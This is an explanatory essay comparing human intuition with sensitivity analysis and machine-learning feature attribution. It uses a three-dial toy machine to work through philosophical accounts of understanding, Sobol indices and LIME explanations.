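# Does knowing which inputs matter amount to understanding? Intuition, sensitivity analysis and feature attribution

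## What does it mean to grasp a system by knowing what matters?

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's inputs influence its output. Feature attribution, a newer family of methods from machine learning, takes one output of a trained model and scores how much each input contributed to it. Both give each input a number, with larger numbers for inputs that matter more. People who have worked with a system for years often seem to have a similar sense of which inputs matter most, without calculating anything. An experienced cook knows that an extra ten minutes in the oven will spoil a sponge cake but an extra pinch of sugar will not. An engineer who has looked after the same pump for a decade knows which readings to worry about. Either might struggle to explain the physics. It is not obvious whether knowing which inputs matter, and how much, amounts to understanding a system or only tends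 to accompany it.

Sensitivity analysis came out of the statistical design of experiments and developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers gained computers on which to run their models. Environmental modellers, nuclear safety engineers and economists use it, and the European Union requires it for policy assessment. Machine-learning researchers later developed their own ways of explaining models, largely without reference to the older field. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues give this history in *Position Paper* (2023) and argue that the newer methods are a form of sensitivity analysis.

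In an early method from image recognition, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered one patch of a photograph at a time and watched how much this changed the classification by a neural network (a program that learns its own connection strengths from examples). According to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Salience Maps*, it was a surprise that the classification depended on narrow, recognisable parts of the picture.

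### Inputs, parameters and baselines

An input is a quantity that someone feeds into a system, such as an applicant's income, one pixel of an image or the sugar in a cake. Machine-learning researchers call it a feature. The output is what the system produces, which in these examples is a credit score, the label "dog" or the cake. A parameter is a number inside the system that stays fixed while the system runs, such as the strength of one connection in a neural network.

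Sensitivity analysts draw this line differently. Scholbeck and colleagues count anything an analyst can vary as an input, including model parameters. That makes sense for someone studying a climate model whose constants are uncertain, but it blurs a difference that matters to the person using the system. A cook, for example, can change the amount of sugar but not the temperature at which egg white sets.

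A score for an input's contribution also needs a baseline, which is the reference input, or spread of inputs, that the contribution is measured against. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant who earns 40,000 a year. Her income helps her when she is compared with an applicant who earns nothing, but hurts her when she is compared with the average applicant, who earns 50,000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the usual choices of baseline: an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the material, like a blurred copy of an image. It concludes that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of inputs means little until its author states them.

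### A machine with three dials

Picture a machine with three dials, each of which turns between −1 and 1, and a display that shows

x1·x2 + ½·x3

where x1 is the position of dial 1, and so on. The dial positions are the inputs, the number on the display is the output, and the ½ is a parameter.

When dial 2 is at 0, turning dial 1 from −1 to 1 doesn't change the output, because dial 1 is multiplied by zero. When dial 2 is at 1, the same turn raises the output by 2. How much dial 1 matters therefore depends on where dial 2 is set, or on which positions of dial 2 we average over. When the effect of one input depends on the value of another, the two inputs are said to interact. Dial 3 doesn't interact with the other dials, so a given turn of it changes the output by the same amount wherever they are set.

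In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin illustrated the same difficulty with two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each lays. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Dials 1 and 2 are like the mortar and the bricks, while dial 3's contribution can be measured separately, like that of a man laying his own bricks. Lewontin concluded that where causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the separate causes of a single event.

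Attribution methods can still assign such quantities because each adopts a rule for dividing up joint effects. Lewontin's argument doesn't rule this out, but it casts doubt on the idea that the resulting share is a fact about the machine alone, so that anyone using a different rule would be wrong. His conclusion is compatible with Sarpong and Commey's on this point.

We can answer the question of which input matters more if we ask it about the variation among many outputs instead of about a single output. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, illustrates this with the area of a rectangle, which is also a product. It makes no sense to say that one rectangle owes its area more to its length than to its width. But in a group of rectangles that all have the same width, the differences in area come entirely from length.

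Lewontin thought people tended not to notice that, after this move, the answer describes the group as much as it describes the causes. Genes may account for little of the variation in a trait because they barely affect it, or because everyone in the population happens to carry the same versions of the genes that do, and you can't distinguish these cases by analyzing the variation. Likewise, if every reading in a logbook was taken with dial 2 at zero, dial 1 accounts for none of the variation, and you won't learn that dial 1 can matter from a thousand more readings of that kind.

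### What corresponds to what

A person's experience, such as a cook's from baking many cakes, corresponds to the samples an analyst collects by running a model at many settings and recording the outputs. Kleppmann's blog post *Intuition has no transfer encoding* (2010) describes how each experience leaves a small trace even after the person has forgotten it, and how these traces add up over the years to an intuitive understanding of the parts of the world that the person has encountered.

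The qualification at the end matters because an analyst picks the settings and can spread them evenly over the whole range, while a cook gets whatever settings the job supplies. A cook who has used only one oven is like the person reading that logbook. One who always adds lemon and salt together will also have trouble telling which of them improved the dish. And the analyst is usually studying a model, which she can rerun as often as she likes with everything else held fixed, whereas conditions in a kitchen always vary a little.

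A feel for importance corresponds to the weights. Scholbeck and colleagues explain two common tasks in sensitivity analysis: *factor prioritization*, the search for the inputs that matter most, and *factor fixing*, the search for those that matter so little that the analyst can leave them alone. A skilled cook also knows what to watch and what to ignore. But the cook's feel is about cakes in general, whereas an attribution, in Sarpong and Commey's narrow sense, splits up one prediction. The cook's feel is closer to global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together over a whole range, than to local sensitivity analysis, which is done at a single setting.

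The feel may not consist of weights at all. Someone who has spent a month with the three-dial machine might know to ignore dial 1 when dial 2 is near zero and to handle it carefully otherwise. A list with one number per dial cannot express this practical knowledge about what matters.

Finally, a hunch corresponds to a prediction. In Kleppmann's account, the brain roughly matches a new situation against its model of the world and immediately makes a prediction. With feature attribution, the model makes the prediction and the attribution method then analyses it. So the cook's hunch ("this needs another five minutes") corresponds to the model's output, and only her sense of *why* it needs five minutes corresponds to the attribution. Because the cook has both the hunch and the sense of why, it is easy to assume that the same process produces both.

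A speaker in Edge's *Insight* holds that intuition draws on tacit knowledge, so "we can't explicitly trace the origins of our intuitive judgments". If so, a cook could predict very well and still be wrong about what her predictions rest on. An attribution method has an advantage over her because it can rerun a model with one input changed and compare the outputs, which she can't do as cleanly with her own judgment. Kleppmann and the Edge speaker both describe how intuition seems to the person who has it, so their accounts are more a source of hypotheses than evidence for them.

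### Ranking, predicting and saying how

Someone who claims to "get" a system could be claiming any of three abilities. The first is ranking the inputs by influence, or at least saying which ones to ignore. The second is predicting the output for a setting they have not seen. The third is explaining how the system's parts combine to produce the output. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, and philosophers disagree about which should count as understanding.

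People can easily learn which inputs matter most without learning to predict the output. A beginner who learns that oven temperature matters more than sugar knows what to check first, but can't predict what a cake will look like after half an hour at 220 degrees.

Predicting the machine's output without knowing how it works takes more patience. A clerk could try every combination of dial positions from −1 to 1, in steps of a tenth, and write down the display each time. Each of the three dials has 21 positions, so the notebook would have 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 lines. The clerk could then use it to approximate the output for any setting fairly well, without having to notice that the machine multiplies anything.

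Someone who can say "it multiplies the first two dials and adds half of the third" knows how the machine works. Because the machine is so small, they can also easily use the formula to predict every output and, once someone has chosen a range and a baseline, to rank the dials. This does not carry over to large systems. Anyone who has the file of a neural network can list every arithmetical operation in it, but they still have to run it to find out what it does with a new photograph.

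*Gears in understanding*, an essay on what makes some mental models more useful than others, offers one way to distinguish the formula from the notebook when both give the right outputs. It separates how well a model fits the world from how tightly the model's variables determine one another. The essay compares a model with loosely connected variables to a road map whose lines are so thick and smudged that the reader can't tell how far a road is from the river, which is a defect in the map whatever the town is like. If ink spills on one line of the clerk's notebook, the clerk can only guess the missing number from its neighbours, while someone with the formula can calculate it.

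Scores for inputs may not show how a system works inside, and for some methods this limit is deliberate. Sarpong and Commey list *implementation invariance* among the properties that an attribution method may have. It requires that two models receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. This is sensible if the goal is to rank inputs, but a method with this property cannot distinguish two machines that behave identically and work differently inside. Scores for a system's internal parts, however, do depend on what is inside.

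### Turning the knobs

People also vary inputs without a computer or a formula to see what an output depends on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended doing this with thought experiments, which he called "intuition pumps". In Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996), he insists that they are not arguments: "Instead of having a conclusion, they pump an intuition." He coined the term for John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules well enough to answer messages in Chinese. Searle wanted readers to agree that the man does not understand the messages, and that a computer following such rules would not either.

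The advice came from Douglas Hofstadter, who put together the book *The Mind's I* with Dennett. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects Dennett's remarks on the subject, quotes the advice to treat the story as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs" to see whether the same intuition still comes out. They found at least five knobs in the Chinese Room: the material of the system, the accuracy of the computation, the size of the system, the kind of being inside the room and the speed at which it works. In sensitivity analysis terms, the details of the story are the inputs and the reader's verdict is the output.

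Dennett worked through a different case on video. It comes from Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen's writing on neuroscience and free will, in which evil scientists design a man called Mr. Puppet for a life of crime, and he kills someone in a drug deal. Greene and Cohen expected readers to agree that he is not really responsible. Dennett changes the story one detail at a time. He replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment, since Greene and Cohen themselves call the scientists' intentions irrelevant. He changes the drug deal to an embezzlement with an inconvenient witness. He renames Mr. Puppet Captain Autonomy, because a name should make no difference. By the end, the killer is a Harvard graduate at Lehman Brothers who pushes a man off a balcony, and it is no longer so clear that he should escape blame.

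This exercise is limited as a sensitivity analysis because Dennett never undoes one change before making the next. It suggests that something among the changes affects the verdict, but doesn't isolate what. The name might have no effect by itself but a large one alongside the evil scientists, which would be an interaction. Harvard and Lehman Brothers are hardly neutral replacements either, and the only measure of the output is Dennett's own reaction and the viewer's. But Dennett says outright that his version does not show that the man is responsible, only that details which should make no difference are affecting the verdict. He has learned something about what matters to the intuition, but not yet how people arrive at it or whether it is correct.

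An intuition's steadiness when a story's details are changed does not show that it is correct. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* raises the possibility that two well-made stories produce opposite intuitions, even though each survives many changes to its details. Dennett also distrusted a thought experiment more the further it departed from reality. That fits the reading of him in *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025), which takes an intuition to be a judgement that expresses a practical competence with words, acquired over years and exercised without deliberating. On that reading, a philosopher's intuition, much like a cook's, comes from ordinary cases, and nobody has experience of a case like an atom-for-atom copy of a shark born to a cow.

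## What counts as understanding a system?

Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that it is more than a feeling. Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern debate about scientific explanation, was wary of appealing to understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy people completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that conspiracy theorists have a rich sense of understanding. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, distinguished the feeling from understanding itself and argued that a person can have either without the other.

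A cook's confidence doesn't settle whether she understands her oven. To understand it, she has to be able to do something, and philosophers disagree about what. On some accounts, someone who has the correct weight for each of a system's inputs already understands the system a little, while on others she doesn't understand it at all.

### Seeing the consequences without calculating

De Regt and Dieks give the account closest to intuition in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (2005), where they ask what makes a theory intelligible to the scientists who use it. De Regt's later book gives a test: scientists find a theory T intelligible if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

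The ideal gas law states that the pressure of a gas times its volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a constant. A student who can only put numbers into the formula and read off the answer doesn't pass the test, but one who sees straight away that squeezing the gas at a steady temperature or heating it in a sealed jar raises the pressure does. This is much like the cook's ability to anticipate what will happen before she has worked anything out.

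The features that make a theory intelligible depend on the skills of the people using it. According to the reviewer, de Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics and finds that picturing a process, or thinking of it as a mechanism, helped physicists in some periods but not in others. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need both an intelligible theory and an explanation based on it that fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

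For a machine that adds up its weighted inputs, a list of signed weights would pass de Regt's test. Anyone who reads the list can see which way the output will move when an input changes. The three-dial machine, which shows x1·x2 + ½·x3, is harder, because nobody could tell from three numbers that turning up dial 1 lowers the output when dial 2 is negative.

De Regt's (2015) account in *Scientific understanding* is also generous because it makes the intelligibility of a theory, not its truth, the crucial condition for understanding. The reviewer worries that this lets in just-so stories, which can be easy to use, consistent and in line with the known facts because somebody invented them to be so. He also notes de Regt's response to an old puzzle about a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow.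 Most people think that only the first calculation explains anything, but de Regt accepts that in some contexts the shadow explains the height.

### Knowing what depends on what

James Woodward uses the same flagpole to argue for a stricter view. Replacing the pole with a longer one lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the light leaves the pole unchanged, so the shadow depends on the pole and not the reverse. Woodward writes in *Explanation* that explanations work by "conveying information about patterns of counterfactual dependence", meaning how the outcome would have differed if something else had. When a chalk-smeared cue ball hits another ball, its momentum helps to explain where the second ball goes, because a different momentum would have sent it elsewhere. The chalk doesn't help to explain this, because wiping it off would have made no difference.

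Woodward developed this view partly in reply to Wesley Salmon's 1971 theory, which came close to treating a list of weights as an explanation. Salmon proposed that explaining an event means listing the factors that are statistically relevant to it, along with the associated probabilities. Woodward objects that very different causes can produce the same statistics. A barometer falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. But we would see the same pattern of relevance if the barometer drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, so we can't tell from the list which causal account is correct.

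This is a problem for weights estimated only by observing a system. It is less of a problem for sensitivity analysis, where the analyst changes an input and runs the model again, which is the kind of experiment Woodward has in mind. However, the analyst is experimenting on the model rather than the system it represents. If a forecasting program relies on barometer readings, the barometer deserves a large weight in any account of the program, but jamming its needle would change the forecast without affecting the storm.

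A person can also have information about dependence without grasping it. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, imagines coming home with his young son to find that their house has burned down. The fire chief tells the boy that faulty wiring caused the fire. Duncan Pritchard, who devised the example, thinks the boy now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, since he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm thinks it depends on what the boy does with the chief's answer. He might simply accept it and be ready to repeat it to his friends, or he might see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. In the second case, Grimm credits him with some understanding, though much less than the fire chief has.

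They disagree mainly about whether understanding has a threshold. Grimm points out that he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, because he knows that the onions cause it and that the time of day and the colour of his shirt don't. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands it better, and could say what would happen with another vegetable that contained them. If Grimm has to know the chemistry to have any understanding, it is hard to see why the chemist shouldn't have to know the underlying physics, and then hardly anyone would understand anything. So Grimm treats understanding as a matter of degree. The more of Woodward's "what if things were different" questions a person can answer, the more she understands.

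On this view, a correct list of weights gives some understanding. A loan applicant who learns that her low income counted most against her can infer that a higher income would probably have helped. But she can't tell how much higher it needed to be, or whether paying off a debt would have worked as well.

The dials show how little we may learn from the list. Suppose we set all three at random, independently of one another, thousands of times, and divide the variation in the display among them. If we split the joint effect of dials 1 and 2 evenly, they get 2/7 each and dial 3 gets 3/7. The dials of a second machine, which shows 0.41·x1 + 0.41·x2 + ½·x3, get the same shares apart from rounding. But when dial 2 is at −1, turning dial 1 up lowers the number on the first machine's display and raises it on the second's. Nobody could predict from the list of weights which of these will happen, because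 the list is the same for both machines.

### Having the explanation without grasping it

Even a complete and correct explanation might not be enough for understanding. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who wants to pass an exam. Models of animal populations often assume that the animals mate at random. Real animals may mate mostly with their neighbours, which leads to more inbreeding than the model predicts. Biologists correct for this by replacing the actual head count with a smaller number, the effective population. The student memorises which of several formulas for this number goes with which kind of animal, and she gets the right answers. Because she learned the formulas from a reliable teacher, she also knows that her explanations are correct. But she has little idea why biologists would use a number other than the actual head count.

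His other example is a physics student who has learned to draw arrows for the forces on a block sliding down a smooth slope. One is the slope's push against the block, which baffles beginners because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. The student draws that arrow correctly because he has practised this problem. In other diagrams, students at this stage tend to leave such arrows out, or add them almost anywhere in the hope that the total comes out right.

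Strevens says that both students lack *grasp*, and he proposes that grasping something means being able to recognise instances of it. Knowing a definition is neither enough nor necessary. The biology student could memorise a definition of effective population and still not know how to use it. A dog owner who couldn't define "dog" can follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell, because she can recognise a dog. To grasp an explanation, a person has to recognise its components and how they fit together.

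Someone with a printout of correct weights may be in the same position as the biology student, depending partly on what the inputs are. If the ratio of debt to income has a large weight, a loan officer can spot a bad ratio in the next application, but a large weight on pixel 40,312 gives her nothing to recognise. A list of weights also doesn't show how the inputs combine, unless the reader assumes that they simply add up.

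The cook is nearly the opposite case. She can tell by feel that a batter is too stiff, so she recognises the components of an explanation she may never have heard. This doesn't yet amount to understanding, since Strevens also requires her to grasp a correct explanation, and even a sniffer dog can recognise explosives without one. But it suggests that years of practice teach people both how to tell when a batter is stiff and how much stiffness matters. These are easy to confuse, but only the second resembles a weight.

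### What is inside the box

A person could answer every question about how a system's inputs affect its output and still have no idea what is inside it. One version of the idea that a model can have "gears" addresses this directly, while another concerns how tightly the model's variables determine one another. For example, a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other could turn the wheel in exactly the same way whether it held three gears or five. A statistician with a hundred thousand readings could predict the wheel's motion perfectly without knowing how many gears the box held. Her model has no "gears" because it doesn't describe the inside of the box. A model has "gears" if opening the box could show that the model was wrong, even though all its predictions about the wheel had come true.

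Knowing how a system works inside matters when part of the system changes. The economist A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it could keep people in work by printing money. But in the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for years. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that the pattern would break down, because their models accounted for how people would come to expect inflation and allow for it. A statistician could have measured the link between inflation and unemployment very accurately from the earlier data and had no warning that it would break down.

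People can sometimes work out part of a system's internal structure from its behaviour alone, if they already know a good deal about that kind of system. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later inferred from small biases in the numbers that one die was slightly shorter between the 3 and the 4 than in the other two directions. This is a claim about the die's physical shape, which anyone who found the die could check with calipers. Jaynes could not have inferred it from the frequencies alone; he also needed to know how dice are likely to go wrong when they are made.

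By this standard, a list of input weights gives no understanding of a system's inside, however accurate it is. Attribution methods with implementation invariance ensure this by design, because they assign the same weights to any two systems that compute the same function, even if their internal parts differ. Weights for internal parts do describe the inside, as in "The second gear makes the most difference." Researchers test such claims on neural networks by disabling parts of them.

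### Explaining an opaque model after the fact

These disagreements matter in practice when a bank turns down a loan based on a neural network's output. The applicant wants to know why, and nobody can tell her by reading through millions of connection strengths. Engineers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the first to explain the decision. One well-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of her application and has the network classify each of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like her real application most heavily, and the weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

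With the dials at 0.5, 0.8 and 0, a method like this would give roughly 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.4. The machine and the sum both give 0.4 at that setting, and they stay close if the dials are turned only slightly. At −0.5, −0.8 and 0, the machine gives 0.4 again, but the sum gives −1.2.

Critics think that such explanations are no better than rationalisations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", because people come to believe they understand the system better when they probably don't. As Fleisher sets out the objection, the simple model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different answers. A model with both of these faults probably can't provide much understanding of the original, so explanations of this type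 don't provide much.

He accepts the first two steps. The second could hardly be false, because a simple model that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. He rejects the third because it would rule out a lot of good science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. Physicists have a more accurate equation that allows for the interactions, yet people who learn the simple law do understand gases better. Biologists use a model with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually to explain why vampire bats share blood with unlucky neighbours. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods "idealisations".

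Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods serve the same purposes. They make the model simple enough for a person to follow. They set the influence of some inputs to zero to mark them as unimportant, just as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. They also ignore large changes to the application, which directs attention to the small ones an applicant is more likely to be able to make. In one case, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background of the pictures. The people who found this out had surely learned something true about the program.

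Fleisher's argument counters the claim that these explanations are bound to fail, but it gives less reason to trust any particular one. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, but someone who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far she can move from her own case before the weights mislead her, as they did with the dials at −0.5 and −0.8. Physicists also know that molecules do attract each other, even when they set the attraction to zero. An applicant who sees a zero next to her savings may well believe that her savings had no effect on the decision.

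Fleisher concedes some of this. He admits that anyone can make a simple, false model, so a model has to predict well before its falsehoods count as idealisations. He also admits that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Mittelstadt and colleagues had already noticed the likeness to scientific models and took it as a reason for doubt. The remaining question is largely empirical and has to be answered for each method and each use.

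### Judging understanding by use

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez wants to stop arguing about what counts as an "explanation", the X in XAI (explainable AI). He reviews several philosophical theories of scientific explanation and concludes that none fits neural networks. He proposes asking instead whether people understand the system, and judging this by whether they can use what they know. He takes the idea partly from Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding something means being able "to tell what would have happened if things had been different" and how to bring about a desired change. Páez also counts the ability to repair a system or to game it as a sign of understanding.

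This approach lets us check whether someone understands a system without guessing at what is in their head. It also allows for different standards. A developer and a loan applicant need to do different things with a credit model, so they may need to understand different things about it. Standards have also changed within physics. Páez quotes de Regt's observation that physicists in the seventeenth century found a force intelligible only if it worked by contact, while in the eighteenth, after Newton's success with gravity, action at a distance had become the model of intelligibility.

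Páez accepts that simplified models are false. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that "Explanations must be wrong", and he thinks a model can be true enough for its purpose. But he is much more critical of attributions than Fleisher is. When people see which features were relevant to a single prediction, he writes, they "know what caused the output, but they do not understand why". They are like the boy who can only repeat what the fire chief told him. Páez cites experiments in which users who saw attribution scores had trouble anticipating what the system would do next. He would rather give users a simplified version of the whole model, such as a small decision tree, so they can follow the branches their case didn't take and see how the inputs combine.

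This seems too harsh by Páez's own standard. If understanding consists in successful use, then a developer who learns from an attribution that her wolf detector relies on snow has some understanding, because she can use that information to find pictures of wolves on grass and fix the detector. Páez himself says that attribution methods are useful to developers.

The standard may also be too easy to meet. The clerk with the notebook of dial readings can use the system successfully just by looking things up. An applicant could game a credit model by copying the application of a friend who got a loan. We would want to see how they cope with a situation they couldn't have looked up or copied.

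### Four tests

One way to deal with so many standards is to test for each separately. The least demanding test is to have people predict the output for a new case of the ordinary kind. For the machine, we would give them dial positions they haven't seen and ask what the display will show. Researchers who do this with people and computer models call it forward simulation. We could ask for a number, or only for the kind of rough answer that satisfies de Regt.

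People can do well at this for the wrong reasons. Suppose dials 1 and 2 were in the same position in every reading someone has seen. She might conclude that the machine squares dial 1 and adds half of dial 3, and her predictions will be right as long as the two dials keep moving together. So the second test is to ask what-if questions, such as what would happen if someone turned dial 1 and left dial 2 alone. She would get this wrong and couldn't know it until somebody tried it. Woodward and Grimm care most about this test, and people who have learned a system only by watching it are likely to find it much harder than the first.

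Another test is to ask people to state the rule, which for the machine means its formula or an equivalent. A skilled operator who predicts well and answers what-if questions correctly may still fail this test because she can't put what she knows into words. A student can pass by reciting a rule he has no idea how to apply, like the one who memorises a definition of effective population. This test is therefore not enough on its own.

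The last test is to describe the mechanism, and even someone who knows the correct rule can fail it. A machine can multiply two numbers indirectly by squaring their sum, squaring their difference, and taking a quarter of the first square minus the second. With 0.6 and 0.5, the squares are 1.21 and 0.01, and a quarter of 1.21 − 0.01 is 0.3, which is 0.6 × 0.5. This machine gives the same output at every setting as one that multiplies directly, so no test of its normal behaviour could tell them apart.

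The difference between knowing the rule and knowing how the machine works matters when something breaks. If the part that squares the difference gets stuck at zero, the machine still gives the right answer whenever dials 1 and 2 are in the same position. But with dial 1 at 0.6, dial 2 at −0.5 and dial 3 at 0, it shows almost zero when it should show −0.3. Someone who knows only the rule can tell that this answer is wrong but would have to open the case to find out why, while someone who knows how the machine works could guess which part to replace.

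## How does sensitivity analysis measure influence?

Sensitivity analysts usually compare a model's outputs at different inputs without examining its internal workings. They can turn these comparisons into one number per input in several ways, and for the three-dial machine, the dial that ranks as most important depends on the method.

### Nudging one input

The oldest measure is the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The machine shows x1·x2 + ½·x3, so the derivative is x2 for dial 1, x1 for dial 2, and always ½ for dial 3. With every dial at the centre, the derivatives are (0, 0, ½), so only dial 3 seems to matter. With every dial at 1, they are (1, 1, ½), and dials 1 and 2 each matter twice as much as dial 3.

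Local sensitivity is the derivative of a model's output with respect to one input, taken at a particular point. Machine-learning researchers compute the same derivative for each pixel of an image to draw gradient maps. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), the mathematician Ilya Sobol′ points out that local sensitivity describes one particular solution of a model, whereas a global measure describes the model itself.

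The derivative of an output with respect to an input, which is how much the output changes per unit of that input, depends on the units used. Suppose a cake loses 2 grams of water for each extra minute in the oven and half a gram for each extra degree. Time looks four times as influential as temperature. If the cook measures time in seconds instead, its derivative drops to a thirtieth of a gram per second, and temperature looks fifteen times as influential as time. To avoid this problem, an analyst can multiply each derivative by the size of a typical change in that input. If the oven typically drifts by 20 degrees and the cook typically misjudges the time by 2 minutes, temperature accounts for 10 grams and time for 4, whatever the units.

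Some analysts instead change every input by the same percentage and plot the results as a "spider diagram". Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, object that real inputs rarely vary by equal percentages. The size of a percentage change can also depend on the units. For an oven at 180 degrees Celsius, ten per cent is 18 degrees, but the same temperature is 453 kelvin, and ten per cent of that is 45 degrees. Ranking inputs measured in different units requires deciding how much each of them varies, and the derivative doesn't contain that information.

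### Changing one input at a time

Many analysts take bigger steps. They set every input to its usual value, then move one input to its minimum and its maximum, recording the output each time, and put it back before moving the next. On the machine, this takes one run with every dial at the centre and six more. The display stays at 0 when dial 1 or dial 2 moves, and goes from −½ to ½ when dial 3 moves. The output can be anywhere from −1½ to 1½, but an analyst would conclude from these runs that it always lies between −½ and ½ and that dials 1 and 2 do nothing.

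The method is popular partly because it is easy to interpret. If only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input. But the effects of moving inputs separately don't necessarily add up to the effect of moving them together. Moving dials 1 and 2 together from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, although moving either alone does nothing.

Kozlova and Yeomans give the everyday example of revenue, which is price times quantity. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at 10 euros each. Raising the price by 2 euros adds 200 euros of revenue, and so does selling 20 more units, but doing both adds 440. The extra 40 euros come from the interaction between price and quantity, which can't be seen by changing only one input at a time.

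Moving inputs in pairs would reveal this interaction. But ten inputs make 45 pairs, and testing pairs can still miss interactions among three or more inputs. If a machine multiplied its three dials together, moving any two of them from the centre would leave the display at 0.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible settings form a cube, and each run is a point in it. Runs that change one input from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so they all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only about 0.25% of the equivalent cube, and the runs all lie on just ten lines through the ball's centre.

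The 0.25% is a little misleading by itself, because any finite number of points fills none of the space, wherever the analyst places them. Still, a randomly chosen setting of the ten inputs will almost certainly be outside the ball, where the one-at-a-time analyst has never looked. Missing this region is harmless if the model is linear, meaning that it just adds up weighted inputs, because the derivatives are then the same everywhere. But an analyst who has only looked along those ten lines can't tell whether the model is linear.

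### Dividing up the variation

Before using a global method, the analyst has to specify a range for every input. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) notes that local methods don't need this step.

The best-known global measures are Sobol's indices, which divide up the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean). If Y is the output and Xi is one of the inputs, the first-order index of Xi is

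Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

The first-order sensitivity index measures the influence of a single input, Xi. To calculate it, we hold Xi at some value, average the output over all the settings of the other inputs, and see how much that average varies as we change Xi. We then divide the variance of that average by the total variance of the output. If the inputs are independent, the index is the fraction of the output's variance that we would expect to remove by learning the true value of Xi.

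The total index is

E[Var(Y | all inputs but Xi)] / Var(Y)

This time we hold all the *other* inputs fixed, measure how much the output varies as Xi changes, and average that over the settings of the others. Dividing this average by the output's total variance gives the fraction of the variance we would expect to remain if we knew every input except Xi.

Suppose the dials are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each position then has a variance of 1/3. The product x1·x2 has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and ½·x3 has a variance of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. These add up to 7/36.

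Dial 3 doesn't interact with the other dials, so its first-order and total indices are both 1/12 divided by 7/36, which is 3/7. Wherever we hold dial 1, the average display is 0, because dial 2 is as likely to be negative as positive. Since that average never varies, dial 1's first-order index is 0. But if we hold dials 2 and 3 still and turn dial 1, the output has a variance of x2²/3, which averages 1/9 over the settings of dial 2. Dividing that by 7/36 gives dial 1 a total index of 4/7. Dial 2 has the same indices as dial 1.

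| | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the centre | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Derivative with every dial at 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| First-order index | 0 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Total index | 4/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 |

Dial 3 ranks first by the first-order index and last by the total-order index. For someone guessing the display, it is the best dial to look at if they can see only one, and the best to skip if they can see all but one.

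The first-order indices add up to 3/7. The other 4/7 comes from the interaction between dials 1 and 2, and since both of their total indices include all of it, the total indices add up to 11/7. Sobol′ compares this to a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element may have a small index while the pair has a large one, which suggests that the output depends mainly on compounds containing both elements.

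Reporting both the first-order and total indices distinguishes the original machine from the one that shows 0.41·x1 + 0.41·x2 + ½·x3, which looked identical when we split the joint share evenly. The two indices are equal for a weighted sum, so the second machine has 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43 in both rows. But even together, the indices don't give the direction of an input's effect. A machine that shows −x1·x2 + ½·x3 has the same indices as the original, although every turn of dial 1 has the opposite effect.

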